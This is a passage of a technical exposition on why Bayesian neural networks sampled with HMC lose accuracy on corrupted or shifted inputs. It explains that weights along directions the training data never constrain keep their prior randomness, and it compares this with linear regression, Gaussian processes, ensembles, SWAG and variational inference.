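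For each neuron $j$, the combination $\sum_i c_i w_{ij} - c_0 b_j$ therefore keeps its prior distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$, and MAP sets it to zero. A test input that breaks the linear dependence disturbs the Bayesian model average but leaves the MAP prediction unchanged. The constant $c_0$ matters because preprocessing often changes the value of black pixels from zero to another constant. Step 3 requires a Gaussian prior with equal variances. A Laplace prior changes shape under rotation, so this proof does not cover it, but Lemma 1 does.

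Real inputs are more often nearly constant along a direction than exactly so, and there the posterior narrows by degrees. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, define posterior contraction as the total variance of the weights under the prior minus their total variance under the posterior. For linear regression with a noise variance of one, it equals

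$$\alpha^2 \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha^{-2}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the sum, over the training examples, of the squared input along direction $i$. A direction with $\lambda_i = 0$ does not contract at all. With $\alpha^2 = 1/100$, the variance halves when $\lambda_i = 100$. A set of 60,000 images reaches that total if the average square along the direction is only 1/600. The first layer of a classifier is not a linear regression, but the formula suggests that with this much data a direction must be very close to constant to keep most of its prior variance.

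### Convolutional filters and image patches

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image, using the same weights everywhere. It applies the same weights to the black border and the strokes in the middle, so dead pixels don't necessarily leave any of those weights unconstrained. The networks that failed on CIFAR-10-C were convolutional and classified photographs, which seldom have dead pixels, so the explanation must be extended to cover them.

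Proposition 3 treats a convolution as a fully connected layer applied separately to every patch of the image. For filters of $K \times K$ pixels and $C$ colour channels, the relevant patches are all those of size $K \times K \times C$ in the training images, including any padding at the edges. If some linear combination of the values is constant across all these patches, the matching combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution, and MAP sets it to zero.

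In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a combination that subtracts a pixel from its neighbours is close to zero in most patches. Random noise changes each pixel separately and makes such combinations large. This fits the finding that noise especially harmed both photograph networks, but the proposition covers only exact dependence. Experiments are needed to determine how far it extends to the near-dependence in photographs.

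### Testing the explanation

Principal component analysis is one way to test the prediction. It finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by how much the training examples vary along each one. The lowest-variance components of MNIST are constant or almost constant across the training examples, so the weights along them should follow the prior.

Izmailov and colleagues projected the first-layer weights onto these components. Along the low-variance components, the HMC samples had almost exactly the same spread as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They found the same pattern in a small convolutional network when they used the components of 5-by-5 patches, and it held for different prior scales.

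In a second test, the researchers varied only the direction of the noise, adding Gaussian noise to the test digits along either the 50 highest-variance or the 50 lowest-variance components. Noise along the high-variance components affected the fully connected MAP network and the model average about equally. MAP was very robust to noise along the low-variance components, but the average lost accuracy. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because a general weakness of the sampled networks, such as poor individual accuracy, would not obviously matter more for one direction of noise than the other.

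Standard corruptions shift the inputs in many directions at once. MNIST-C is a collection of corrupted MNIST test digits, and the researchers added the Gaussian noise from the worked example to it. The table gives the accuracy of the fully connected network with a Gaussian prior.

| Test digits | MAP | Bayesian model average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
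| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

The two methods score almost the same on clean digits but differ by 27 points under Gaussian noise. The convolutional network's Bayesian average also did poorly, scoring only 32.7% under the same noise. Deep ensembles of ten networks beat it consistently across the corruptions. It failed worst under brightness and fog, where with a Laplace prior it did no better than guessing while the ensemble stayed above 90%. These two corruptions also raise the average pixel value, which is a further cause of the failures.

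Changing the shape of the prior did not solve the problem. The researchers tried Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors, and a family that replaces the square in the Gaussian's exponent with other powers, each at several scales. Student-t priors, which have heavy tails, matched or beat MAP on shifts, rotations and other geometric changes. No prior matched MAP on every corruption, and all did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. Lemma 1 helps explain this because it holds for any prior that treats the weight as independent, so a new shape only changes the distribution the random values come from. A narrower prior makes those values smaller but also restricts the weights the network needs.

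### Why noise hurts more than translation

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ adds variance $s^2$ along every direction, including those in which clean digits never vary. Izmailov and colleagues projected noisy digits onto the principal components of the training set and found that the variance had risen by similar amounts along all of them, for both whole images and patches.

Moving a digit sideways affects a convolutional network differently. The shifted image contains much the same patches in new places, so the projections of its 5-by-5 patches onto the training components hardly change. The convolutional Bayesian network was therefore very robust to translation. A fully connected network isn't protected in this way, because it has a separate weight for each pixel and the shift can move a stroke onto a pixel that used to be black.

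The same reasoning helps explain the results on images from a different source. The researchers tested the digit classifiers on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, which they cropped and converted to greyscale. With the convolutional network, the Bayesian average was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP and the ensemble. The photographs have textured backgrounds and uneven light, so their patches plausibly break many of the regularities found in white strokes on a black background.

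But with the fully connected network, all the methods performed about equally on SVHN. This result does not fit the explanation well, because house numbers also have nonzero values at the border pixels whose weights are random in the Bayesian network. A fully connected network trained on centred digits may transfer so badly to house numbers that even MAP is inaccurate, which would leave little room for the Bayesian network to do worse, but the experiment did not test this.

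In Shift-MNIST, ten added pixels reveal the correct class during training but are no longer informative at test time. A network that relies on them fails because it learned a misleading pattern through weights that the data did constrain. The Bayesian average was more accurate than MAP, at 90.8% versus 88.7% with the fully connected network and 64.3% versus 48.6% with the convolutional one, though an ensemble of convolutional networks reached 73.0%. Exact averaging can therefore improve accuracy under one kind of shift and greatly reduce it under another, even with the same digits and networks.

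### Very small training sets

Unconstrained directions can cause problems even without covariate shift. A first-layer neuron has 785 incoming weights, including the bias. Fifty training images span at most 50 dimensions, so they leave at least 735 directions unconstrained for each neuron. A new digit from the same source will usually have some component along these directions.

Izmailov and colleagues trained the fully connected network on small subsets of MNIST and tested it on ordinary digits.

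| Training images | MAP | Bayesian model average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

The 13-point gap at 50 images disappears by 1,000. The researchers suggest that a thousand digits are enough to show which directions stay constant across the whole dataset. A border pixel that is black in all thousand is almost always black in the test set too, so its random weight does no harm there. With 50 images, many directions that vary across the whole dataset look constant by chance.

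The result is consistent with the explanation but does not rule out others. With so few examples, the posterior is also wide in useful directions, and a fixed prior may be too influential. A test like the one with chosen noise directions could separate these causes.

### Dead neurons and products of inputs

The same argument applies to hidden units. A dead neuron outputs zero for every training example, just like a pixel that is always black, so its outgoing weights keep their prior distribution. If a test input activates the neuron, its output is multiplied by random weights drawn from that prior.

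Whether a neuron is dead depends on the weights in earlier layers, which differ between posterior samples, so the result is conditional. Given earlier weights that make the neuron dead, its outgoing weights follow the prior. Izmailov and colleagues expected that very deep networks with many surplus weights might often have dead neurons, but they did not measure how often this happens or how much it reduces accuracy.

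Linear dependence matters in most networks because their layers begin by forming linear combinations. Other architectures have other weak points. The researchers took a simplified form of the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, a component designed to learn arithmetic, which multiplies powers of its inputs:

$$f(x, w) = \prod_j (x^j)^{w_j}$$

Suppose some product of powers equals one throughout training, as when one input is always the reciprocal of another. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the dependence into a linear one, so after a rotation one weight $\bar{w}$ keeps its Gaussian prior. If the product takes the value $c$ at test time, the MAP prediction ignores the change, because MAP sets $\bar{w}$ to zero. The averaged prediction acquires the factor

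$$\mathbb{E}\left[c^{\bar{w}}\right] = e^{\alpha^2 (\ln c)^2 / 2}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 10$, this is about 14. The researchers acknowledge that such dependencies may be uncommon in real data. The example shows that the danger depends on the data and the architecture together. A regularity in the data is harmful if the architecture has a weight that has an effect only when that regularity breaks.

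### Prior conformity and harmless flat directions

Later work found prior-like weights well beyond the first layer of a digit classifier. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) use the term "prior conformity" to mean that the posterior of an individual weight tends to resemble its prior in a network with many surplus weights.

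Their simplest example is a linear network with one input, $M$ hidden units and one output, $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\, x$. The network has $2M$ weights, but the data can determine only the slope $\beta = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}$. Among weight settings with the right slope, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance as $M$ grows, and the covariance between the two weights of a hidden unit is $\beta/M$. A wide network can therefore fit the data even though almost every weight, taken individually, looks like a random draw from the prior.

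For general networks, Kobialka and colleagues use a local Gaussian approximation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. Near a well-fitting setting, the inverse of the posterior covariance is approximately

$$J^\top \Upsilon J + \alpha^{-2} I$$

where $\Upsilon$ measures how sharply the likelihood responds to the outputs. Along a direction $v$ with $Jv = 0$, the data term vanishes and the variance is $\alpha^2$, as under the prior. This extends the idea of Proposition 2 from the first layer to every weight, at the price of being local and approximate.

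A later study checked the pattern with far more samples than earlier ones, including 10 million from 10,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers fitted to a small table of aerofoil measurements. Weights in the middle layers closely matched the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. This seems to contradict the digit experiments, but the table has only a few distinct measurements with little redundancy among them, whereas an image has hundreds of pixels that carry overlapping information. Even in the middle layers, the weights remained strongly correlated with one another, so the network may have learned something when each weight's distribution resembles the prior.

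Kobialka and colleagues present prior conformity as a benefit because it makes the weights easier to understand in advance and the smoother posterior may help some samplers. They did not examine corrupted inputs, and a match with the prior does not by itself predict how a network will behave on them. That behavior depends on whether the weight direction is flat for every possible input or only for those seen in training.

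*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) points out that dividing $w_1$ by a positive number and multiplying $w_2$ by the same number leaves the ReLU network $f(x) = w_1 \phi(w_2 x)$ unchanged for every input. An exact posterior may spread widely along such a flat direction without affecting predictions, under covariate shift or otherwise.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) adds a third weight to show both kinds of flatness at once. The network is $f(x) = \theta_1 \phi(\theta_2 x) + \theta_3$, and the only training input is $x = 1/3$. The settings below all fit a training label of 1.

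| $(\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3)$ | Output at $x = 1/3$ | Output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1, 0)$ | 1 | 3 |
| $(6, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$ | 1 | 3 |
| $(0, 1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |

The second row rescales the weights in the first without changing the function, while the third row changes the output everywhere except at the training point. More training inputs rule out changes like the one in the third row, but no amount of data rules out the rescaling.

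Both sorts can look harmless on familiar data. Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points from a two-dimensional spiral. Moving the weights along the 500 flattest directions by half the length of the weight vector left every label unchanged, while a move about 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions visibly altered the decision boundary. They concluded, reasonably for ordinary test inputs, that the undetermined directions held no additional information about the function and that leaving them out would save effort.

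Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, also tested such directions on unfamiliar inputs. They calculated how a nudge to the starting weights of a small digit classifier, which had 4,810 weights, changed the trained weights. Along about 3,000 directions, training left the nudge almost unaltered. Nudging the trained weights along these directions had virtually no effect on the network's outputs for ordinary test digits. For images of white noise, the effect was about as large as for any other direction. It was also substantial for digits with inverted colours, which people can still read.

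In the same study, an untrained network of the same kind had about 600 directions with almost no influence on its outputs for test digits, but only about 65 for white noise. A harmless direction must be flat for every input, including white noise, which suggests that roughly nine in ten of the 600 were flat only because of how digits look. Training on white noise instead of digits left hardly any directions unchanged, whereas shuffling the labels had little effect on the directions left unchanged. This agrees with Proposition 2, which doesn't involve the labels. The study used ordinary training, so it supports the geometry of the explanation but doesn't measure the Bayesian average.

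Disagreement along these directions can also be useful. Miani builds an approximate posterior that varies only along them, arguing that they represent the different ways a model could be wrong while still fitting its data, and reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Models should disagree about an image of white noise, but not about a digit with a little noise at its border. The training images provide no evidence to distinguish these cases because their borders never varied. The independent Gaussian prior treats the weights on border pixels like any others, and that assumption carries over to the posterior.

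## Linear regression, where averaging leaves the prediction intact

Weights that keep their prior distribution make the sampled models disagree on a shifted input, and they can also move the average of the models' outputs. In Bayesian linear regression only the first effect occurs, which makes it a useful comparison for neural networks.

### Why the average equals the MAP prediction

In linear regression the label is $y = w^\top x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let the prior be $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_0)$, and put the $n$ training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

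$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|\mathbf{y} - Xw\|^2 - \frac{1}{2} w^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} w$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is a Gaussian. Collecting the quadratic and linear terms gives its covariance $\Sigma$ and its mean $\mu$:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Sigma X^\top \mathbf{y}$$

A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so $\mu$ is also the MAP estimate. Since $w^\top x$ is linear in $w$, the average prediction is $\mathbb{E}[w^\top x] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top x = \mu^\top x$, which is also the MAP estimate's prediction. In the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), Rasmussen and Williams attribute this agreement to symmetries in the model and the posterior, and warn that it does not hold in general.

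Now suppose that every training input is perpendicular to some vector $v$, so $Xv = 0$, and that the prior is $\Sigma_0 = \alpha^2 I$. Then $\Sigma^{-1}v = v/\alpha^2$, and therefore $\Sigma v = \alpha^2 v$. The weights' component along $v$ keeps its prior variance. Its mean is zero, because

$$\mu^\top v = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbf{y}^\top X \Sigma v = \frac{\alpha^2}{\sigma^2}\mathbf{y}^\top X v = 0$$

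Take a test input $x$ in the subspace that the training inputs span, and shift it by $v$. The mean prediction stays at $\mu^\top x$, while the variance of the prediction becomes

$$(x+v)^\top \Sigma (x+v) = x^\top \Sigma x + \alpha^2\|v\|^2$$

The added term is $v^\top \Sigma_0 v$, the prior variance of the shift's effect on the output, $w^\top v$. Izmailov and colleagues state this formula for any prior covariance $\Sigma_0$, but it also requires $w^\top v$ to be independent, under the prior, of the model's outputs on the training inputs. If the prior correlates them, the data indirectly change the distribution of $w^\top v$, and the mean prediction can change. The usual prior, with equal variances and no correlations, always meets this condition.

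### An example with two inputs

Suppose the two inputs are equal in every training example. The training set has the input $(1, 1)$ with label 2 and the input $(2, 2)$ with label 4, and the noise and each weight's prior have variance one. The formulas give

$$\mu = \left(\tfrac{10}{11}, \tfrac{10}{11}\right), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -5 \\ -5 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The prior shrinks both weights from 1 to 0.91. The last two test inputs in the table are equally far from $(1, 1)$, but only $(4, -2)$ is off the line that contains the training data.

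| Test input | Mean and MAP prediction | Variance of $w^\top x$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| $(4, 4)$ | 7.27 | 2.91 | 1.71 |
| $(4, -2)$ | 1.82 | 18.18 | 4.26 |

Individual posterior samples predict badly at $(4, -2)$. The weights $(1.62, 0.20)$ predict 1.82 at $(1, 1)$ but 6.06 at $(4, -2)$. The swapped weights $(0.20, 1.62)$ are equally probable and predict $-2.42$ at $(4, -2)$. The two errors cancel exactly, as they do for every such pair.

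Whether the extra variance is useful depends on the true relation between inputs and label. If the label is the sum of the inputs, its expected value at $(4, -2)$ is 2. The MAP model, whose only uncertainty is the label noise, gives that value a log-likelihood of $-0.94$, compared with $-2.40$ for the Bayesian average. If the label is twice the first input, the training data look the same but the expected label is 8. The MAP model then scores $-20.0$ and the average $-3.4$. Corruptions resemble the first case because they don't change the correct label. In that case, the Bayesian model loses some log-likelihood because its variance is larger than needed, but its point prediction is no worse.

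### Gaussian process regression

Linear regression becomes much more flexible when $x$ is replaced with a list $\psi(x)$ of fixed functions of $x$, called features. The derivation does not change, because the model is still linear in its weights. A Gaussian process generalises this to infinitely many features. It is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and for the linear model it is $\psi(x)^\top \Sigma_0 \psi(x')$.

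Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ those between the training inputs and a test input $x_*$. The posterior mean and variance at $x_*$ are

$$k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The mean again equals the estimate from a penalised fit, in this case kernel ridge regression, as Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. Kernel ridge regression picks the single function that minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times a squared norm, which is larger for rougher functions. The two agree when $\lambda = \sigma^2/n$, a result that goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. Averaging over infinitely many functions therefore gives the same point prediction as ordinary regularised training.

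With linear features, the mean prediction stays fixed when the input moves off the training subspace, but with other kernels it can change. For example, with the common kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2)$ and a single training example, moving the test input from the training input to a point three units away in any direction multiplies the mean prediction by $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$, which brings it close to the prior mean of zero. This may be a poor prediction, but averaging doesn't cause it, because kernel ridge regression makes exactly the same one.

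The posterior variance also has a meaning outside Bayesian statistics. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior variance plus the noise variance equals the squared worst-case error of kernel ridge regression, over all functions of norm one under a norm that accounts for the noise. A large variance under shift therefore means that the ridge regression estimate could be far wrong.

### What a ReLU changes

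A neural network applies a non-linear function to the weighted inputs of its first layer, so errors that cancel before that function may not cancel after it. For example, suppose a hidden neuron receives an input $a$ from the pixels whose weights the training data constrain, and a corruption brightens some border pixels, whose weights still follow the prior. For a given image, the border pixels' contribution varies across posterior samples as a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, which was about 3 in the earlier example of noisy digits.

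If the neuron were linear, its average output would be $a$, as in linear regression. To average a ReLU, write the total input as $a + sz$ with $z$ a standard Gaussian, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the standard Gaussian's density and cumulative probability. The neuron outputs zero unless $z > -a/s$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(a + sz)] = a\int_{-a/s}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,dz + s\int_{-a/s}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = a\,\Phi\left(\tfrac{a}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\left(\tfrac{a}{s}\right)$$

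The first integral is the probability that the neuron is active. The second follows because $z\varphi(z)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(z)$. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) goes through the same steps. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) credits Frey and Hinton with first reporting the formula for neural networks, in 1999. It also gives the variance, from which the last column below follows.

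| Input $a$ | Output without noise | Average output, $s = 3$ | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.76 | 2.08 |

Without noise, the output is flat up to zero and then rises with a slope of one. With noise, the slope of the average output is $\Phi(a/s)$, which increases only from 0.37 to 0.63 between $a = -1$ and $a = 1$, so the neuron is nearly linear over this range.

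A network needs these bends to compute anything that a linear model cannot. For example, two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of a number, since $|a| = \text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(-a)$. At $a = -1$, 0 and 1 the correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1, but with $s = 3$ the averages are 2.53, 2.39 and 2.53. All three are too high by more than 1, and the difference between the middle and the ends has shrunk from 1 to 0.13. Drawing more posterior samples would estimate these averages more precisely but would not correct them.

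The damage depends on how large $s$ is compared with $a$. At $a = 10$ the average output is 10.0003, because the noise almost never pushes the input below zero. Noise that distorts the average output of weakly responding neurons can therefore leave that of strongly responding ones almost unchanged. This also helps explain why a mild corruption may do little harm while a severe one of the same type does a lot.

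For a regression network, the mean prediction can change without limit. If a single dead pixel takes a large value $c$, then $s = c\alpha$ and each first-layer neuron's average output grows like $0.4\,c\alpha$. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the mean prediction of a deeper network also changes with $c$, provided the contributions from the later layers do not average to exactly zero. In linear regression, the dead pixel's contribution always averages to zero because its zero-mean weight multiplies $c$ directly.

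### The limit for classification

A classifier also uses a non-linear function to turn its scores into probabilities, but in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes, that step alone does not change the predicted class. Suppose a score of 2 gives the first class a probability of 0.88. Averaging over Gaussian noise in the score with a standard deviation of 3 lowers this to 0.72. The average stays above 0.5 however large the noise is, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. As in linear regression, the unconstrained weight reduces confidence without changing the prediction.

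Hidden layers remove this protection, as the earlier example of a dead pixel with a large value $c$ showed for a network with one hidden layer. The formal version of Proposition 1 in the appendix by Izmailov and colleagues, labelled 1″, gives the conditions for deeper networks. Let $z_W$ be the class scores that a sampled network would compute if its first hidden layer received only that pixel's weights and all biases were zero. These scores do not depend on the image. The result requires the following:

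- The prior makes the pixel's weights independent of all the others.
- The norm of the other weights has an upper limit $B$.
- The activation function satisfies $\phi(cz) = c\,\phi(z)$ for positive $c$, as ReLU does, and can enlarge differences between its inputs only by a limited factor.
- The largest score in $z_W$ exceeds every other by more than some margin $\epsilon$.

Divided by $c$, which does not change their order, the scores equal $z_W$ plus an error from the biases and the rest of the image. If one layer can enlarge a difference by at most a factor $L$, the error in a network with $l$ layers of weights is at most about

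$$\frac{B}{c}\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{l-1}\right)$$

Once $c$ is large enough to make this much smaller than $\epsilon$, the error cannot change which class scores highest, so the sampled network predicts the same class whatever the rest of the image shows.

Other samples have different weights and may predict other classes. As $c$ grows, each network's probability for its predicted class approaches 1, so the averaged probability of a class approaches the share of samples that predict it. That share is the same for every image, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, the average would be right about 10% of the time, though its confidence might at least be low if the samples' predictions were spread widely.

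A Gaussian prior violates the second condition. The argument still holds for each sample individually, but the value of $c$ at which the image stops mattering differs between samples. Real corruptions are also far from this limit. Under strong Gaussian noise, the Bayesian average still classified 43% of the digits correctly.

### An older failure, caused by too much contraction

Researchers had criticised Bayesian model averaging long before 2021, for nearly the opposite reason. In *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, Domingos (1997) averaged sets of classification rules and found that the posterior gave very unequal weights to models of similar accuracy, often leaving a single model with all the influence. In tests on currency trading rules, averaging over all possible rules typically gave the same result as using the best one. In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting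 Problem*, Domingos (2000) reported that Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates than two simpler methods of combining models, and attributed this to overfitting.

The weights become so unequal because each extra mistake divides a model's likelihood by a constant factor. If every model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8, that factor is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. When one model errs on 19% of 1,000 examples and another on 20%, the second makes ten more mistakes, so the first gets $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as much weight.

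Minka (2002) answered in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that the method was doing what it should. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the models generated all the data, and the weights express uncertainty about which one. In Minka's example, a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each candidate model is one circle. An equal vote among the three is always right, but the posterior concentrates on the circle that fits slightly better, so the average gets worse as the training set grows. Bayesian averaging can reproduce the vote only if the candidate models include combinations of circles.

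*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) explains the problem in general terms. The loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual models, and it can be much smaller if their errors differ. The Bayesian posterior minimises a bound on that average loss, so with enough data it concentrates on the best single model, even when a mixture would predict better. In Masegosa's example, a linear regression assumes less noise than the data contain. The posterior narrows around the best line and the predictions become overconfident, whereas a posterior that kept some spread in the intercept would match the data better.

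The posterior does not always settle on even the best single model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result by Grünwald and Langford in which the posterior of an infinite-dimensional classifier forever puts most of its weight on some bad model, though which one keeps changing. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) similarly warns that the choice of model can change drastically with a new dataset from the same source.

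These failures arise because the set of models contains no good one, or because the posterior cannot concentrate on it, and they can occur without covariate shift. In the digit experiments the set did contain a good model, since the MAP network handled noise along the low-variance directions well. Izmailov and colleagues therefore treat their problem as a separate one, caused by the posterior not contracting. More data from the same source worsens the average in Minka's example, whereas in the digit experiments it leaves a border pixel's weights exactly as random as before.

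Masegosa's remedy, which rewards models for disagreeing on the training data, would not remove this randomness. A border pixel's weights change neither the fit nor the measured disagreement. They affect only the term in Masegosa's objective that penalises distance from the prior, and that term is smallest when their distribution matches the prior.

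## Cheaper approximations that do better on the same tests

An approximation that captures less of the posterior can miss the random weights that disturb the exact average. In their April 2021 study, Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with six methods that need less computation, using the same photographs. All six were more accurate than HMC on the corrupted photographs. The best, a stochastic-gradient sampler, was eight points more accurate than HMC. It needed 10,000 passes through the training data per chain, while HMC needed tens of millions in total.

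### Fidelity and robustness on corrupted photographs

Four of the six methods are stochastic-gradient samplers. The first, plain Langevin sampling, adds random noise to ordinary training steps. The second adds momentum, the third also raises and lowers the step size in cycles, and the fourth also scales each weight's steps separately. The last two columns below give the share of images for which a method's most probable class matches HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

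| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Match with HMC, clean | Match with HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Langevin | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Langevin with momentum | 89.4% | 78.2% | 92.0% | 79.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
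| Momentum, cycles and scaling | 87.5% | 73.4% | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |

On corrupted images, the two cyclical samplers match HMC better than plain Langevin sampling does, but they are less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues took this as a further sign that a more faithful approximation can be less robust.

The rest of the table gives little support to the idea that methods closer to HMC do worse on corrupted images. The single network matches HMC least and is also the least accurate of the approximations on corrupted images. Variational inference has the second-lowest match and only middling accuracy. The sampler with scaling is five points less accurate than plain Langevin sampling on corrupted images, but it also matches HMC slightly less well on clean images, so a closer match to HMC is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy.

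Agreement on corrupted images is also a biased measure, because HMC gets 29% of them wrong. A method with 78.8% accuracy must disagree with HMC on at least 7.9% of the images, because it is right that much more often. Clean images give a fairer comparison, since accuracy varies less there. The four methods that match HMC best on clean images are also the four most accurate on corrupted ones.

Among these methods, those that agree more closely with HMC on familiar data are also more robust, and HMC itself is the only clear exception. This suggests that which part of the posterior a method misses matters more than how much of it the method misses.

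Izmailov and colleagues argued that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than several methods that researchers accept as Bayesian, but the published figures only partly support this. Ensembles do better than variational inference on both kinds of image, but only about as well as Langevin sampling. According to the paper's text, the ensemble is closer to HMC than Langevin sampling is in total variation distance on clean images, but the published distances are 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for Langevin sampling.

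### Methods that stay close to a trained network

In June, Izmailov and colleagues explained why several approximations avoid the problem. The simplest is the deep ensemble, in which each member approximates a MAP estimate. A MAP estimate is unaffected when a corruption breaks a linear dependence among the inputs, so the members' average is unaffected too. The members still make different predictions because training from different random starts leads to different solutions, but these differences come from weights that affect the training predictions.

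SWAG, the method that MultiSWAG applies to several networks at once, fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. Along an unconstrained direction weight decay alone moves the weights, so a component that starts at $v_0$ equals, after $t$ steps of size $\eta$,

$$v_t = \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\right)^t v_0$$

This shrinks smoothly towards zero, so the weights that SWAG records late in training are nearly identical along this direction. The fitted Gaussian is therefore very narrow there, although the true posterior is as wide as the prior.

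The Gaussians in MultiSWAG add variety only along directions in which the weights move during training, which leaves out the directions that harm HMC. MultiSWAG's success on blurred photographs therefore could not be used to predict how the full posterior would behave, although it seemed to show that covering more of the posterior improves robustness.

With dropout, the underlying network is still an approximate MAP estimate, in which no first-layer neuron responds to the unconstrained directions. The neurons left after dropout switches some off therefore don't respond to them either.

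The June paper has no new measurements to support these arguments for SWAG and dropout. The arguments also explain only why the methods keep the robustness of a single trained network. The ensemble's six-point lead over the single network on corrupted photographs must come from averaging, which evidently does help under shift when the individual networks are sound.

### Variational inference and the shape of the Gaussian

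Variational inference chooses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Lambda$ of its Gaussian $q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Lambda)$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the training data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Along a direction that the training data don't constrain, the fit is constant, so only the penalty matters, and it is smallest when $q$ matches the prior.

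Izmailov and colleagues show that if $q$ can have any valid covariance matrix $\Lambda$, the best $\Lambda$ has the unconstrained direction as an eigenvector, with the prior variance $\alpha^2$ as its eigenvalue. A variational method with a full covariance matrix therefore has the same weakness as HMC.

The mean-field version, which most practitioners use, allows only a diagonal $\Lambda$. It can set the spread of each weight but cannot correlate weights, so it usually cannot be wide along a direction that combines several weights while staying narrow across it.

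Linear regression shows the size of the effect, because there the best mean-field variance has a simple formula. It is the inverse of the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the exact posterior covariance:

$$\Lambda_{ii} = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n}(x_n^i)^2\right)^{-1}$$

In the earlier example with training inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, the exact posterior has a variance of 1 along the difference of the two weights and $1/11$ along their sum. The mean-field variance is $1/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1/6$ in every direction. At the shifted input $(4, -2)$, the variance of the prediction is 18.2 under the exact posterior and drops to 3.3 under the mean-field approximation.

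More data widens the gap. After a thousand examples at $(1, 1)$, the mean-field variance is $1/1001$ in every direction, while the exact posterior still has a variance of 1 along the difference between the two weights. The mean-field variance is far too small in that direction, which the data don't constrain, but the small variance protects the network from corruptions that make the two inputs differ.

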